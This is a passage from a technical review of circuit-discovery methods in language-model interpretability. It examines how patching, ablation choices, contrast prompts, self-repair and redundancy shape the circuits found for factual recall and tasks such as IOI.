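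The first task concerns whether the model starts reciting memorised text. The clean prompt stops just before the model's prediction departs from that text. The corrupted prompt is a similar sentence from outside the memorised set, after which the model predicts the memorised token. The second task compares a clean prompt that includes the next memorised token with a corrupted prompt that has the model's predicted token instead. For example, the memorised text continues with "He" after "is a Polish weightlifter.", but the model predicts "competed" after "is a Polish weightlifter who".

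For the branch task, Lasy and colleagues found a circuit with only 14 edges, or 0.04% of the model, and a faithfulness of 0.98. The size depends heavily on the score. For the 14-edge circuit, they used a score that counts how often the memorised token comes first. When they measured that token's logit instead, they needed 78 edges for noising and 141 for denoising. For the decision task, the circuits ranged from 141 to 5,614 edges, depending on the score and the direction of patching.

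The researchers doubted that 14 edges could be the whole mechanism, and the circuit transferred poorly to the decision task. It had some effect there in noising, with a faithfulness of 0.41, but did poorly in denoising. The 141-edge decision circuit had a faithfulness of 1.00 on the branch task. Lasy and colleagues conclude that a circuit that can start recitation can also sustain it, but not the other way round.

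The branch circuit may be so small for a simpler reason. The clean and corrupted prompts differ only in their last token, and that token strongly limits what can come next in any text, memorised or not. For example, a full stop is usually followed by a new sentence, and "who" by a verb. Fourteen edges might be enough to carry the identity of the last token, and the passage might be stored in parts of the model that both prompts activate in the same way.

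Tests on other kinds of text are consistent with this. On web pages, noising the 14-edge circuit reduced the model's reproduction of memorised tokens from 90.5% to 4.5%, while denoising it raised reproduction only from 5.2% to 23.8%. Disrupting a recitation appears to need much less of the model than producing one. The circuit also stopped working under zero and mean ablation, so its high score depends on the paired prompts.

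### One or two heads for countries

The strongest evidence that facts are local comes from Spectral Circuit Analysis, the method in *Beyond Patching*. It ranks components without corrupted prompts, although its loss still compares the right answer with a wrong one. For each of 100 examples, the researchers write five paraphrases, such as "According to encyclopedia sources, Tirana, the capital of", and average the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights. They then use singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which these averaged gradients vary. A component ranks highly if it has a large share of these directions and its layer's gradients are consistent across examples.

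To test a ranking on GPT-2 small, the researchers patch the top heads together and measure the gap between the resulting effect and the effect of patching all 144 heads. On a task that asks for a famous person's country of citizenship, the gap almost disappears after 10 to 20 heads. On the capital–country task, the new method beats EAP and both versions of EAP-IG within the first ten heads. On the profession task, the new method needs 20 to 40 heads to reduce the gap to about 0.2, while EAP-IG needs 5 to 15.

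The ranking behind these curves includes only attention heads, and their end point is the effect of patching every head. A curve can therefore fall to zero even if MLP blocks hold most of the information. The researchers also describe the patching as noising in some places and denoising in others, and the two methods can identify different heads as important.

A second analysis compares 12 tasks and sorts components by whether they serve most tasks, one family of tasks or a single task. *Beyond Patching* calls factual recall the most isolated family. The researchers measure what a set of components contributes by restricting the residual stream to the directions associated with that set and recording the rise in the logit difference.

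| Set of components | Size | Capital–country | Person–country | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by most tasks | 9 | 1.47 | 1.25 | 4.51 |
| Factual family | 1 or 2 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Specific to capital–country | 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The size of the factual set is uncertain because the text describes two heads but the table lists one component. Two heads would better explain the set's z-score of 67.6, since the highest score the text reports for a single head on capital–country is 46, for L8H11.

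The z-scores make these effects look larger than they are. They compare each set with random sets of the same size, and a random component has almost no effect on performance in these tasks. A rise of 0.82 on person–country gives a z-score of 119 because the random results vary by less than 0.01. The rises are under one logit, and the rise of 0.59 is about a tenth of the full model's logit difference in the tests by Hanna and colleagues. The nine shared heads, all in the first three layers, help more on both factual tasks.

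L8H11 appears to be the component in the last row. The researchers describe it as reading an attribute from an entity, most strongly for capitals. But it raises the score on gender bias as much as on capital–country, so it is not dedicated to storing geography.

The factual family is also narrower than its name suggests, since it contains only capital–country and person–country, and the answer to both is a country. Naming a famous person's profession requires stored facts too, but in GPT-2 small the analysis groups that task with tasks about gendered pronouns, and in Pythia-160M it belongs to no family. The method may have isolated a mechanism for naming countries rather than one for recalling facts. Countries were also a special case in Chughtai and colleagues' study of Pythia-2.8B.

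The single-head result partly repeats in Pythia-160M. Head L9H4 raises capital–country by 0.30 and person–country by 0.39, with no significant effect on any other task. But the analysis labels the head as specific to person–country, and the component it labels as part of the factual family raises the two tasks by 0.02 and 0.00. The labels also depend on the threshold for counting a component as shared. In GPT-2 small, lowering that threshold by 20% changed the labels of 36 of the 168 components.

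### Few edges, many components

Yu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between facts and rules, because they used the same model, method and ablation for both. Their circuits keep about 2% of the edges for both IOI and facts, but the factual circuits have almost five times as many nodes, so each node keeps on average only about a fifth as many edges as a node in the IOI circuit.

Two features of the tasks could exaggerate the difference in node count. IOI and grammar require choosing between two answers, while factual prompts require finding the right one among many. The factual dataset also averages about 800 facts per relation, so a circuit may need many nodes to cover facts that use different ones.

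The MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues covers larger models and includes IOI, arithmetic and science questions from the ARC dataset. The science questions are an imperfect test of recall because the model also has to pick a letter. If the corrupted prompt keeps the question and changes the order or lettering of the options, patching will trace how the model picks a letter, not how it recalls the science. In that case, a high score on ARC would not show that a method can find stored facts, and a low score could reflect trouble with the multiple-choice format.

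Whether a fact looks local also depends on which step of recall a study measures. Extraction by attention heads can be compact, as with people's countries in *Beyond Patching* and athletes' sports in Pythia-2.8B. Storage looks much more spread out, since looking up the athletes' sports took five MLP blocks. A method that ranks only heads will miss the MLP lookup and make the fact look more local than it is.

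## How the contrast prompt and the ablation shape the result

Patching traces only the difference between two prompts, so it misses anything a component does identically on both, even if the model relies heavily on it. This matters a great deal on factual prompts, because part of what produces the answer is the same for every subject.

### A head that cancels out

In an example with invented numbers, the clean prompt is "Tirana, the capital of" and the corrupted prompt is "Brasilia, the capital of". One head attends to "the capital of" and adds 3 to the logit of every country. On the Tirana prompt, the logits are 8 for "Albania", 6 for "the" and 3 for "Brazil". Without the head, "Albania" drops to 5 and "Brazil" to 0, so the model continues with "the" instead of a country. The probabilities below are calculated over these three words only.

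| What replaces the head's output | Albania minus Brazil | Probability of "Albania" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean run) | 5 | 88% |
| Its value on the Brasilia prompt | 5 | 88% |
| Its mean over capital–country prompts | 5 | 88% |
| Zero | 5 | 27% |

The head scores zero for two reasons. Its output is the same on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing under any metric. Zero ablation does remove its contribution, but both countries' logits fall by 3, so the logit difference stays at 5. A researcher has to change both the ablation and the metric to detect the head.

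EAP multiplies the gradient by the difference between a component's outputs on the two prompts, which is zero here. EAP-IG, RelP and the curvature correction all keep that factor, so their better gradients do not help.

The faithfulness test does not reveal the omission either. It gives everything outside the circuit its value from the Brasilia run, so the head still adds 3 to every country. A circuit can therefore have a faithfulness of 1 and still depend on a head it leaves out. If a researcher sets everything outside the circuit to zero, the model may stop naming countries. This may partly explain why ACDC's factual circuits scored 0.1% when Yu and colleagues tested them with zeros, although zeros also disturb a model in other ways.

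Miller, Chughtai and Saunders describe a similar case in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. The model is one of the compiled Tracr models, so its program is known, and it computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which does not vary between prompts. Resampling preserves this information but zero ablation destroys it, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation.

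ACDC scored poorly with resampling on the two Tracr models because Conmy and colleagues compared its circuits with the edges needed under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under resampling, and found that ACDC and two other methods recovered both circuits perfectly. They conclude that the ablation "partly determines the task".

### Changing the relation instead of the subject

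Researchers usually create the contrast prompt by changing the subject of the original prompt. For example, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) pairs "Paris is the capital of" with "Rome is the capital of". Benchmarks also tend to fix the pairing. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the MIB benchmark assigns each prompt one counterfactual so that evaluations are consistent. This makes methods comparable, but none of them can detect anything the two prompts share.

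To find the country head, a researcher can keep Tirana and change the question, from "Tirana is in the country of" to "Tirana is in the continent of". The logit difference then compares "Albania" with "Europe". Suppose head R adds 3 to every country when the question asks for one, and nothing otherwise. Head S responds only to the city: for Tirana it adds 2 to both "Albania" and "Europe", and for Brasilia it adds 2 to "Brazil" instead. Noising each head lowers the logit difference by these amounts:

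| Head | Tirana becomes Brasilia | "Country" becomes "continent" |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 3 |
| S | 4 | 0 |

Each contrast misses the head that the other finds. R and S are simplified versions of the relation heads and subject heads in Pythia-2.8B. A head that depends on both the city and the question would show up in both searches.

Combining the two searches still leaves out whatever all the prompts have in common, such as being in English. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that patching from an Italian version of a sentence would show where a model represents the language. They recommend exploring with narrow contrasts, then using a wide set of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle. For a factual circuit, that would mean varying the subject and the relation together.

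The choice of wrong answer also affects which heads the metric can detect. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and compares the logit of "Virginia" with that of "Milan". A head that raises the logits of all American states would raise "Virginia" but not "Milan", so its effect would not cancel in the metric. The head would still go undetected if the corruption left its output unchanged.

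### Noise, metrics and windows in GPT-2 XL

Causal tracing pointed to the middle MLP blocks at the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda tested how much this result depends on the method. They built 145 pairs of facts with the same number of tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They corrupted the subject either by adding Gaussian noise to its embeddings, as in causal tracing, or by replacing it with the other subject in the pair. Then they restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP blocks at the subject's last token.

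The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with replacement on every metric tested. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never enters in ordinary use. Their evidence comes from IOI. On clean prompts, the name movers give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" keeps this pattern but swaps the names' roles, whereas noise splits the attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers the whole logit difference after replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

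The two corruptions also remove different information. Noise removes everything about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a landmark, while replacing it with a temple in Kyoto keeps the properties the two landmarks share. Some of the peak under noise could come from MLP blocks that restore these shared properties. The experiment does not distinguish this explanation from the one about unnatural states.

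Changing the metric affects which tokens seem to matter. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With probability and replacement, the last token dominates. With logit difference and noise, the middle tokens have the larger total.

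The width of the restored window also affects the result. With the original noise and probability metric, restoring one MLP block at a time gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 blocks together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high, respectively, as the sum of the single-block effects. Restoring a whole window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, or the blocks may do something together that none of them does alone. In either case, the measured effect is that of the whole window, not of the layer at its centre.

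These results weaken the claims that recall peaks sharply in the middle MLP layers and that it happens mostly at the subject's last token. They have less effect on the broader claim that early and middle MLP blocks add information about the subject, because Geva and colleagues' experiments and the sports study support it without using noise.

Researchers also cannot discount every result that relies on noise. Zhang and Nanda found the opposite pattern on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, where replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. The two corruptions gave nearly the same results on multiplication.

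### The sports circuit under resampling

The *Fact Finding* study of athletes' sports isolated its circuit with mean ablation. Miller and colleagues tested the circuit again with resampling. They paired each clean prompt with a corrupted one about a player of a different sport, such as Phil Simms (football) with Babe Ruth (baseball). They kept the circuit's edges clean, replaced all the others with their values from the corrupted prompt, and checked which of the three sports had the highest logit. The circuit's accuracy fell to 0%.

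That is worse than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. Mean ablating the entire model gives about 33%, because an average over all the athletes favours no sport. Resampling adds a signal for a sport that is always wrong. Suppose the circuit adds 2 to "football", and the rest of the model adds 3 to the sport of whichever athlete it is processing. With mean ablation, the rest of the model adds about 1 to each sport, so football still scores highest. With resampling, it adds 3 to "baseball", which then scores higher than football's 2.

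Accuracy makes the drop look more complete than it is. A circuit that ranks the right sport near the top but never first scores 0%, the same as a circuit that does nothing.

Miller and colleagues do not think the result refutes the original study, which aimed to find where recall happens, not a complete circuit. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed the model's performance with both mean ablation and resampling, which supports their view. The two findings are compatible because the model needs these components to recall the sport, but other routes carry enough information about the athlete to outweigh them. The sports circuit is therefore good evidence of where the lookup happens, but it does not show that nothing else contributes.

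### Replacing a component with the best constant

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information about the current prompt, and only this damage reflects what the component was contributing. Spoofing inserts misleading information, such as a signal for Brazil when the prompt is about Tirana, or a value inconsistent with the model's other activations.

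Their method, optimal ablation, keeps spoofing as small as possible by replacing the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x; a), M(x)) over the task's prompts

M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at the constant a, and L measures how much the two outputs differ. Li and Janson start with a at the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

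In theory, optimal ablation never does more damage than zero ablation, mean ablation or resampling from a random prompt. Zero and the mean are constants, so the best constant does no more damage than either. Random resampling inserts one of many possible values, which on average do at least as much damage as the best constant. The guarantee does not cover a paired prompt, such as one that replaces Tirana with Brasilia, because the inserted value then depends on the clean prompt and can preserve useful information about it.

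On IOI in GPT-2 small, for the median component, optimal ablation does 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling from a random prompt and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from these three methods therefore comes from the inserted value. Optimal ablation does 89% as much damage as using a paired prompt, and the two methods rank components similarly, with a correlation of 0.91.

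Optimal ablation makes circuits look more complete. With 1,000 edges on IOI, the best circuits under optimal ablation were 32% closer to the full model than the best under paired prompts, and 88% closer than the best under random resampling.

In causal tracing of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson corrupted the subject's embeddings by replacing them with a trained constant instead of adding noise. They trained the constant on 60% of the facts and tested it on the rest. They scored each component by the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored its clean value.

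| Attention layers restored at the last position | Noise | Trained constant |
|---|---|---|
| Best window of five layers | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Average for windows centred on layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

With the trained constant, the best window was layers 30 to 34. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% when restored alone, so the effect here did not depend on restoring a whole window. This shows more clearly the step in which late attention extracts the answer.

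The high scores are partly due to the method, which trains a constant for each component to make restoring that component as effective as possible. The low scores for layers 15 to 23 are stronger evidence, because those layers recovered almost nothing despite the same advantage.

Replacing the noise with another subject flattened the peak for MLP blocks in Zhang and Nanda's results, while replacing it with a trained constant sharpened the peak for attention in these results. Noise can therefore make recall look either more or less local than another corruption would.

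Optimal ablation would still miss the head that adds 3 to every country. The head's output is the same on every capital–country prompt, so the best constant to replace it with is that same output, and the replacement changes nothing. Including prompts about other relations would make the head's output vary and give it a nonzero score. Optimal ablation also takes a lot of compute, and Mueller and colleagues note that it becomes intractable as models grow.

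### Scoring each position separately

Standard EAP adds up an edge's scores over all token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues identify two problems with this in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can have a total score near zero, and an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

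On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, two choices about how to combine scores across positions changed the ranking of edges more than switching to different data did. Allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while repeating the same ranking on different data changed 3.9%. Summing over positions instead of taking the largest effect changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for different data.

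Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) gives each component a separate node at every position. It also scores the edges that carry information from earlier tokens to an attention head. To score one of these edges, PEAP corrupts a single query, key or value, recomputes the head's output exactly, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient at that output. On the greater-than task, PEAP's circuits were about as faithful as position-blind ones, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

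Averaging these scores over prompts requires the token positions to match. They match in the greater-than task, where every prompt has the same number of tokens. In factual prompts, the subject varies in length, so the fourth token might be part of the subject in one prompt and part of the question in another. Zhang and Nanda avoided this by pairing only facts of equal length, which limited the facts they could compare.

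Haklay and colleagues instead use what they call a schema to divide each prompt into labelled spans. For example, "war" in one greater-than prompt and "Black Plague" in another are both labelled as the subject. They add up an edge's scores within each span and then average over prompts. A language model can write and apply the schema, and it does better when it is also told which tokens most affect the answer.

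The tests of schemas covered greater-than, IOI and a gender bias task, but not factual recall, where choosing the spans would be harder. A single span for the whole subject would merge its last token, where causal tracing showed the largest MLP effects, with the rest. A similar choice mattered on greater-than, where small circuits were less faithful when one span covered the whole start year than when the schema separated its last two digits.

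Giving the last subject token its own span also doesn't work for one-token subjects. Every prompt must contain the same spans in the same order, and a one-token subject has no earlier tokens to put in the other span. The last token is also not always the decisive one. In "Windows Media Player", for example, the decisive token is "Windows". The fixed order further rules out mixing sentences that put the subject first with sentences that put the relation first.

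### How much the same choices change IOI

Results on algorithmic tasks also depend on these choices. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary" and scored heads by logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first two names and kept the second "John", they detected all three name movers and none of the S-inhibition heads. On the greater-than task, they found mostly different heads with noise than with token replacement.

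*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports that replacing a single name would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26 heads on IOI. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the contrast prompt uses three random names. Zhang and Nanda detected 5.5 with their own replacement, so the two studies do not fully agree.

The ablation method also affects a finished circuit's score. The published IOI circuit's score of 87% came from mean-ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. They got lower scores with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and also when they ablated at every position.

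The result even depends on whether scores are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's score by the full model's. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 98%, but the average of the two ratios is 538%. Some individual prompts in the IOI data had ratios in the tens of thousands of per cent.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for inputs on which published circuits differ most from the full model under resampling. The IOI and docstring circuits failed on some ordinary inputs from their own tasks, while the greater-than circuit had no significant failures.

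Some circuits for an algorithmic task also fall to zero, as the sports circuit did, but with the ablations reversed, so neither form of ablation is always the stricter test. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges and tests its circuits with paired prompts. Under mean ablation instead, the docstring circuits score 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, though one in Llama-3.2-1B still scores 0.92.

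Changing the contrast prompt does not always produce a circuit with a different mechanism. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studies how protein language models detect repeated sequences, a task close to copying. The choice of counterfactual affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism, and the circuits found with one kind of counterfactual were largely contained in those found with the others.

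Circuits for IOI therefore depend on the method, as circuits for factual recall do. On IOI, however, researchers can usually tell what a contrast has missed, because the circuit found by hand assigns a step to each group of heads. If a search finds name movers but no S-inhibition heads, they know it missed the step that influences where the name movers attend. No circuit for factual recall is detailed enough to allow the same check.

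The part of the computation that cancels out also matters more for facts. Zhang and Nanda argue that a head that raises every name should not count as part of the IOI circuit, even though the model needs it. Excluding such heads is reasonable when the task is to choose between two names already in the prompt. On a factual prompt, the same rule would exclude the relation heads and late MLP blocks. The circuit could then show how the model chooses Italy over Spain, but not why it names a country instead of a city.

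## Redundant pathways and circuits that are not unique

Most circuit searches score each component or edge separately and keep those with the largest effects. This works only if the effect of removing one part does not depend much on which other parts are still working. In language models the effect often does depend on them, because several parts can do the same job and later layers can compensate for a removed part. A search can then miss parts that matter, or return a different circuit each time it runs.

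### How parts combine

Suppose a component reads two signals, a and b, which both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Its output could be the larger of the two or the smaller. In both cases, the output is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, but patching a alone gives opposite results:

| Output | Fall after noising a | Rise after denoising a |
|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 1 |
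| min(a, b) | 1 | 0 |

Either signal is enough with max, while min requires both. Patching b gives the same results, so using only noising in the search would make both inputs to max appear unimportant.

Components whose effects add up cause a different problem. Suppose 20 components each add 0.05 to the score, in the way that many heads and MLP blocks add to the answer in factual recall. Noising or denoising any one of them correctly measures its contribution of 0.05. But a search with a threshold of 0.1 discards all 20, and the resulting circuit scores 0. If the model gives the right answer whenever the total is above 0.6, any 13 of the 20 are enough, and an accuracy test cannot distinguish between the 77,520 ways to choose them.

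### Telling the cases apart

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates. They run one search by noising and another by denoising, then compare the results. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. The two circuits need to be about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the comparison will mislabel them as AND.

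To check the labels, the researchers removed either one or two edges into the same component in GPT-2 small on IOI, and the results matched what the labels predict. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

A circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate to be faithful, so a search for small, faithful circuits will tend to leave out the other edges. ACDC usually keeps one of the edges, while EAP in theory keeps none. On IOI, greater-than and a task that requires a matching pronoun, as in "Many girls insulted themselves", circuits from the combined search were about as faithful as same-size circuits from noising alone, but removing them did more damage to the model. This difference was largest for EAP. Circuits from the combined search also varied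 less between runs.

The gates have a plausible meaning on IOI. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role in the published circuit, while AND gates usually joined heads with different roles. But the counts of each gate depended on the search method. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of all three edge types, while a method that learns which edges to keep found far more ADDER edges, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each arrangement is in the model. The framework can also still miss large groups of edges that each have a small effect, because both searches can discard them.

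### Self-repair on factual prompts

An OR gate is redundant before any ablation, but a model's later layers can also change their behavior in response to one, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair directly in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual recall prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

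For each layer, the researchers compared two measures of importance at the last token. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with values from other prompts. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers and on most prompts, although it should usually be at least as large, since ablating a layer also removes input that later layers use.

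To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and measured the direct effect of every later layer again. They found two kinds of compensation:

- **Another attention layer does more.** In their examples, ablating an important attention layer, such as layer 18, made layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Most other attention layers barely changed.
- **Late MLP blocks suppress the answer less.** In the intact model, these blocks lower the logit of the top answer. When an attention layer stops raising that logit, they lower it less.

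In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, an attention layer that directly adds 2 to the answer's logit would have a total effect of only about 0.6, and a search with a threshold of 1 would discard it. The paper also reports 92% for layer 23, but this is the share of variance that compensation explains, so it measures how regular the response was, not how much of the lost logit the model recovered.

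Later layers can compensate for an ablation without storing the missing fact, so the 70% does not mean that the model stores most facts twice. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the right answer's logit and later MLP blocks normally remove half of whatever it adds. Removing the layer lowers the logit by only 1, although nothing else in the model supplies the fact. When layer 23 was ablated, almost all the compensation came from MLP blocks suppressing the answer less. Increased contributions from other attention layers mattered more when the ablated layer was earlier.

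*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) later found both responses in one model, Pythia-410M. It removed ten retrieval heads one at a time. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew and suppression by other heads fell almost to zero.

McGrath and colleagues tested one model and ablated whole layers, so their results do not show which heads compensate or whether the same heads do so for different facts. They also measured the logit of a single answer, whereas most circuit searches measure a logit difference. If the late MLP blocks lower the logits of several candidate answers together, reducing that suppression would do less to restore the logit difference.

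### Backup heads in IOI

On the IOI task, researchers know which heads take over when the name movers are removed, because the published circuit includes eight backups for its three name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small. On the paper's prompts, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

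Backups are hard to find in an intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing, so no score based on those quantities can distinguish the two. Their method therefore measures each head's ablation effect with the name movers working and again without them, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows.

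| Method | AUC for finding the eight backups |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.581 |
| Ablating one head at a time | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | 0.665 |
| Growth in ablation effect | 0.941 |

EAP-IG was only slightly better than chance. A version of AtP* that compared scores before and after removing the name movers reached 0.938, so the use of gradients does not itself explain EAP-IG's poor result. A better gradient estimate in the intact model would help much less, because even exact ablation of single heads reached only 0.603.

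The researchers also checked that these heads do the repairing. After removing the name movers, they held the documented backups at their original outputs to keep them from responding, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. When they instead removed three other heads, which did similar damage, the method no longer found the backups.

This approach needs a known set of primary heads to remove, which researchers have for IOI but mostly lack for factual recall. Gong and colleagues also tested it on repeated sequences in eight other models, where the heads it selected improved the circuits more than random heads did. They did not test factual prompts.

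### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Redundancy also means that two searches can find different circuits without either being wrong. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence of random words. For example, after A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, the model should predict D. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, which doesn't change the rule.

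They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, running three extractions per model in each of five conditions. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency band, and the fifth mixed the bands. Below, the overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them.

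| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4B, a circuit for copying rare words and one for copying common words share little more than a third of their combined edges, yet each works almost as well on the other's words. Two circuits extracted from the same frequency band overlap hardly any more, so most of the difference comes from the circuit search. A researcher who compared only the edges might mistake this difference for evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

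Transfer was asymmetric, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while circuits found with more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and included more of the other circuits' edges. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between frequency bands, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

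The circuits have a common core. The edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five was too strict, since that smaller core recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. ACDC seems to select among interchangeable routes for part of the computation, so an edge can be useful without appearing in every condition.

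These results do not show that the model has several complete and separate copying mechanisms. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, which is evidence against a second route that works by itself. This evidence is not conclusive, because corrupted values on the removed edges could overwhelm such a route. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their results directly support the claims that searches are unstable and that multiple subgraphs are valid, but are only consistent with independent pathways inside the model.

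*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives conditions under which two circuits with little overlap must both be accurate. If replacing one set of edges with another changes no logit by more than δ, the right answer's lead shrinks by at most 2δ, so accuracy stays the same as long as the lead was larger than 2δ. The theorem assumes that two such sets exist and that their effects are approximately linear, so it does not show how often real models contain them.

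### Keeping whole components hides missing edges

The way researchers score a circuit can hide these differences. Edge-level scoring keeps only the connections the search selected, while source-level scoring keeps every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection. Most circuit studies use something like source-level scoring, as did the test that gave the 26-head IOI circuit its score of 87%.

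Source-level scoring raised the accuracy of the strict core, the edges found in all five conditions, by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. The core looked almost complete only because this scoring restored connections that the search had not selected. A high source-level score can show that a circuit contains the right components, but not that it connects them correctly.

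EAP-IG did especially badly under edge-level scoring, even though copying is an algorithmic task. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits the same size as ACDC's were right only 2–15% of the time, and they needed two to five times as many edges to recover half of the model's accuracy. ACDC's circuits were slightly more accurate on the words used to find them in every model, but EAP-IG's showed no consistent advantage of this kind.

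### Copying against memorised lookup

Good transfer between circuits would mean little if the tests could not detect two different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore applied the same procedure to their six small transformers that use different components to copy under one cue and to answer from a memorised mapping under another.

Circuits for the same condition had an average overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's data. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of only 0.21. A circuit for one rule had an accuracy of 58% on the other rule, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between the two rules' answers. The procedure can therefore detect large differences in mechanism.

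The memorised mapping is also the closest the study comes to factual recall, since the answers are absent from the prompt. Its circuits had 29 to 47 edges, compared with 73 to 91 for the copying circuits. Arbitrary lookup does not have to produce large or unstable circuits. But each lookup in these four-layer models starts from a single token, whereas a pretrained model often has to combine several tokens to identify a person or place.

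### How much EAP-IG circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and ask how much it changes with the sample. They first used exact patching to measure the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on IOI. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean size, so some variation would remain even with a perfect estimator. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

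Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise. If an edge's score has a standard deviation equal to its mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts leaves an error of about 10%. An error of that size is small enough to identify an edge with a large effect, but it can easily change which edges fall just above or below the cut-off. For example, when Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked edges by EAP-IG score for the copying circuits, edges found in only one condition were mostly near or beyond the cut-off, while edges in the core ranked well above it.

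Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They changed the prompts in three ways and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same dataset with replacement | 0.56 | 0.44 |
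| Generating new datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Rephrasing the prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

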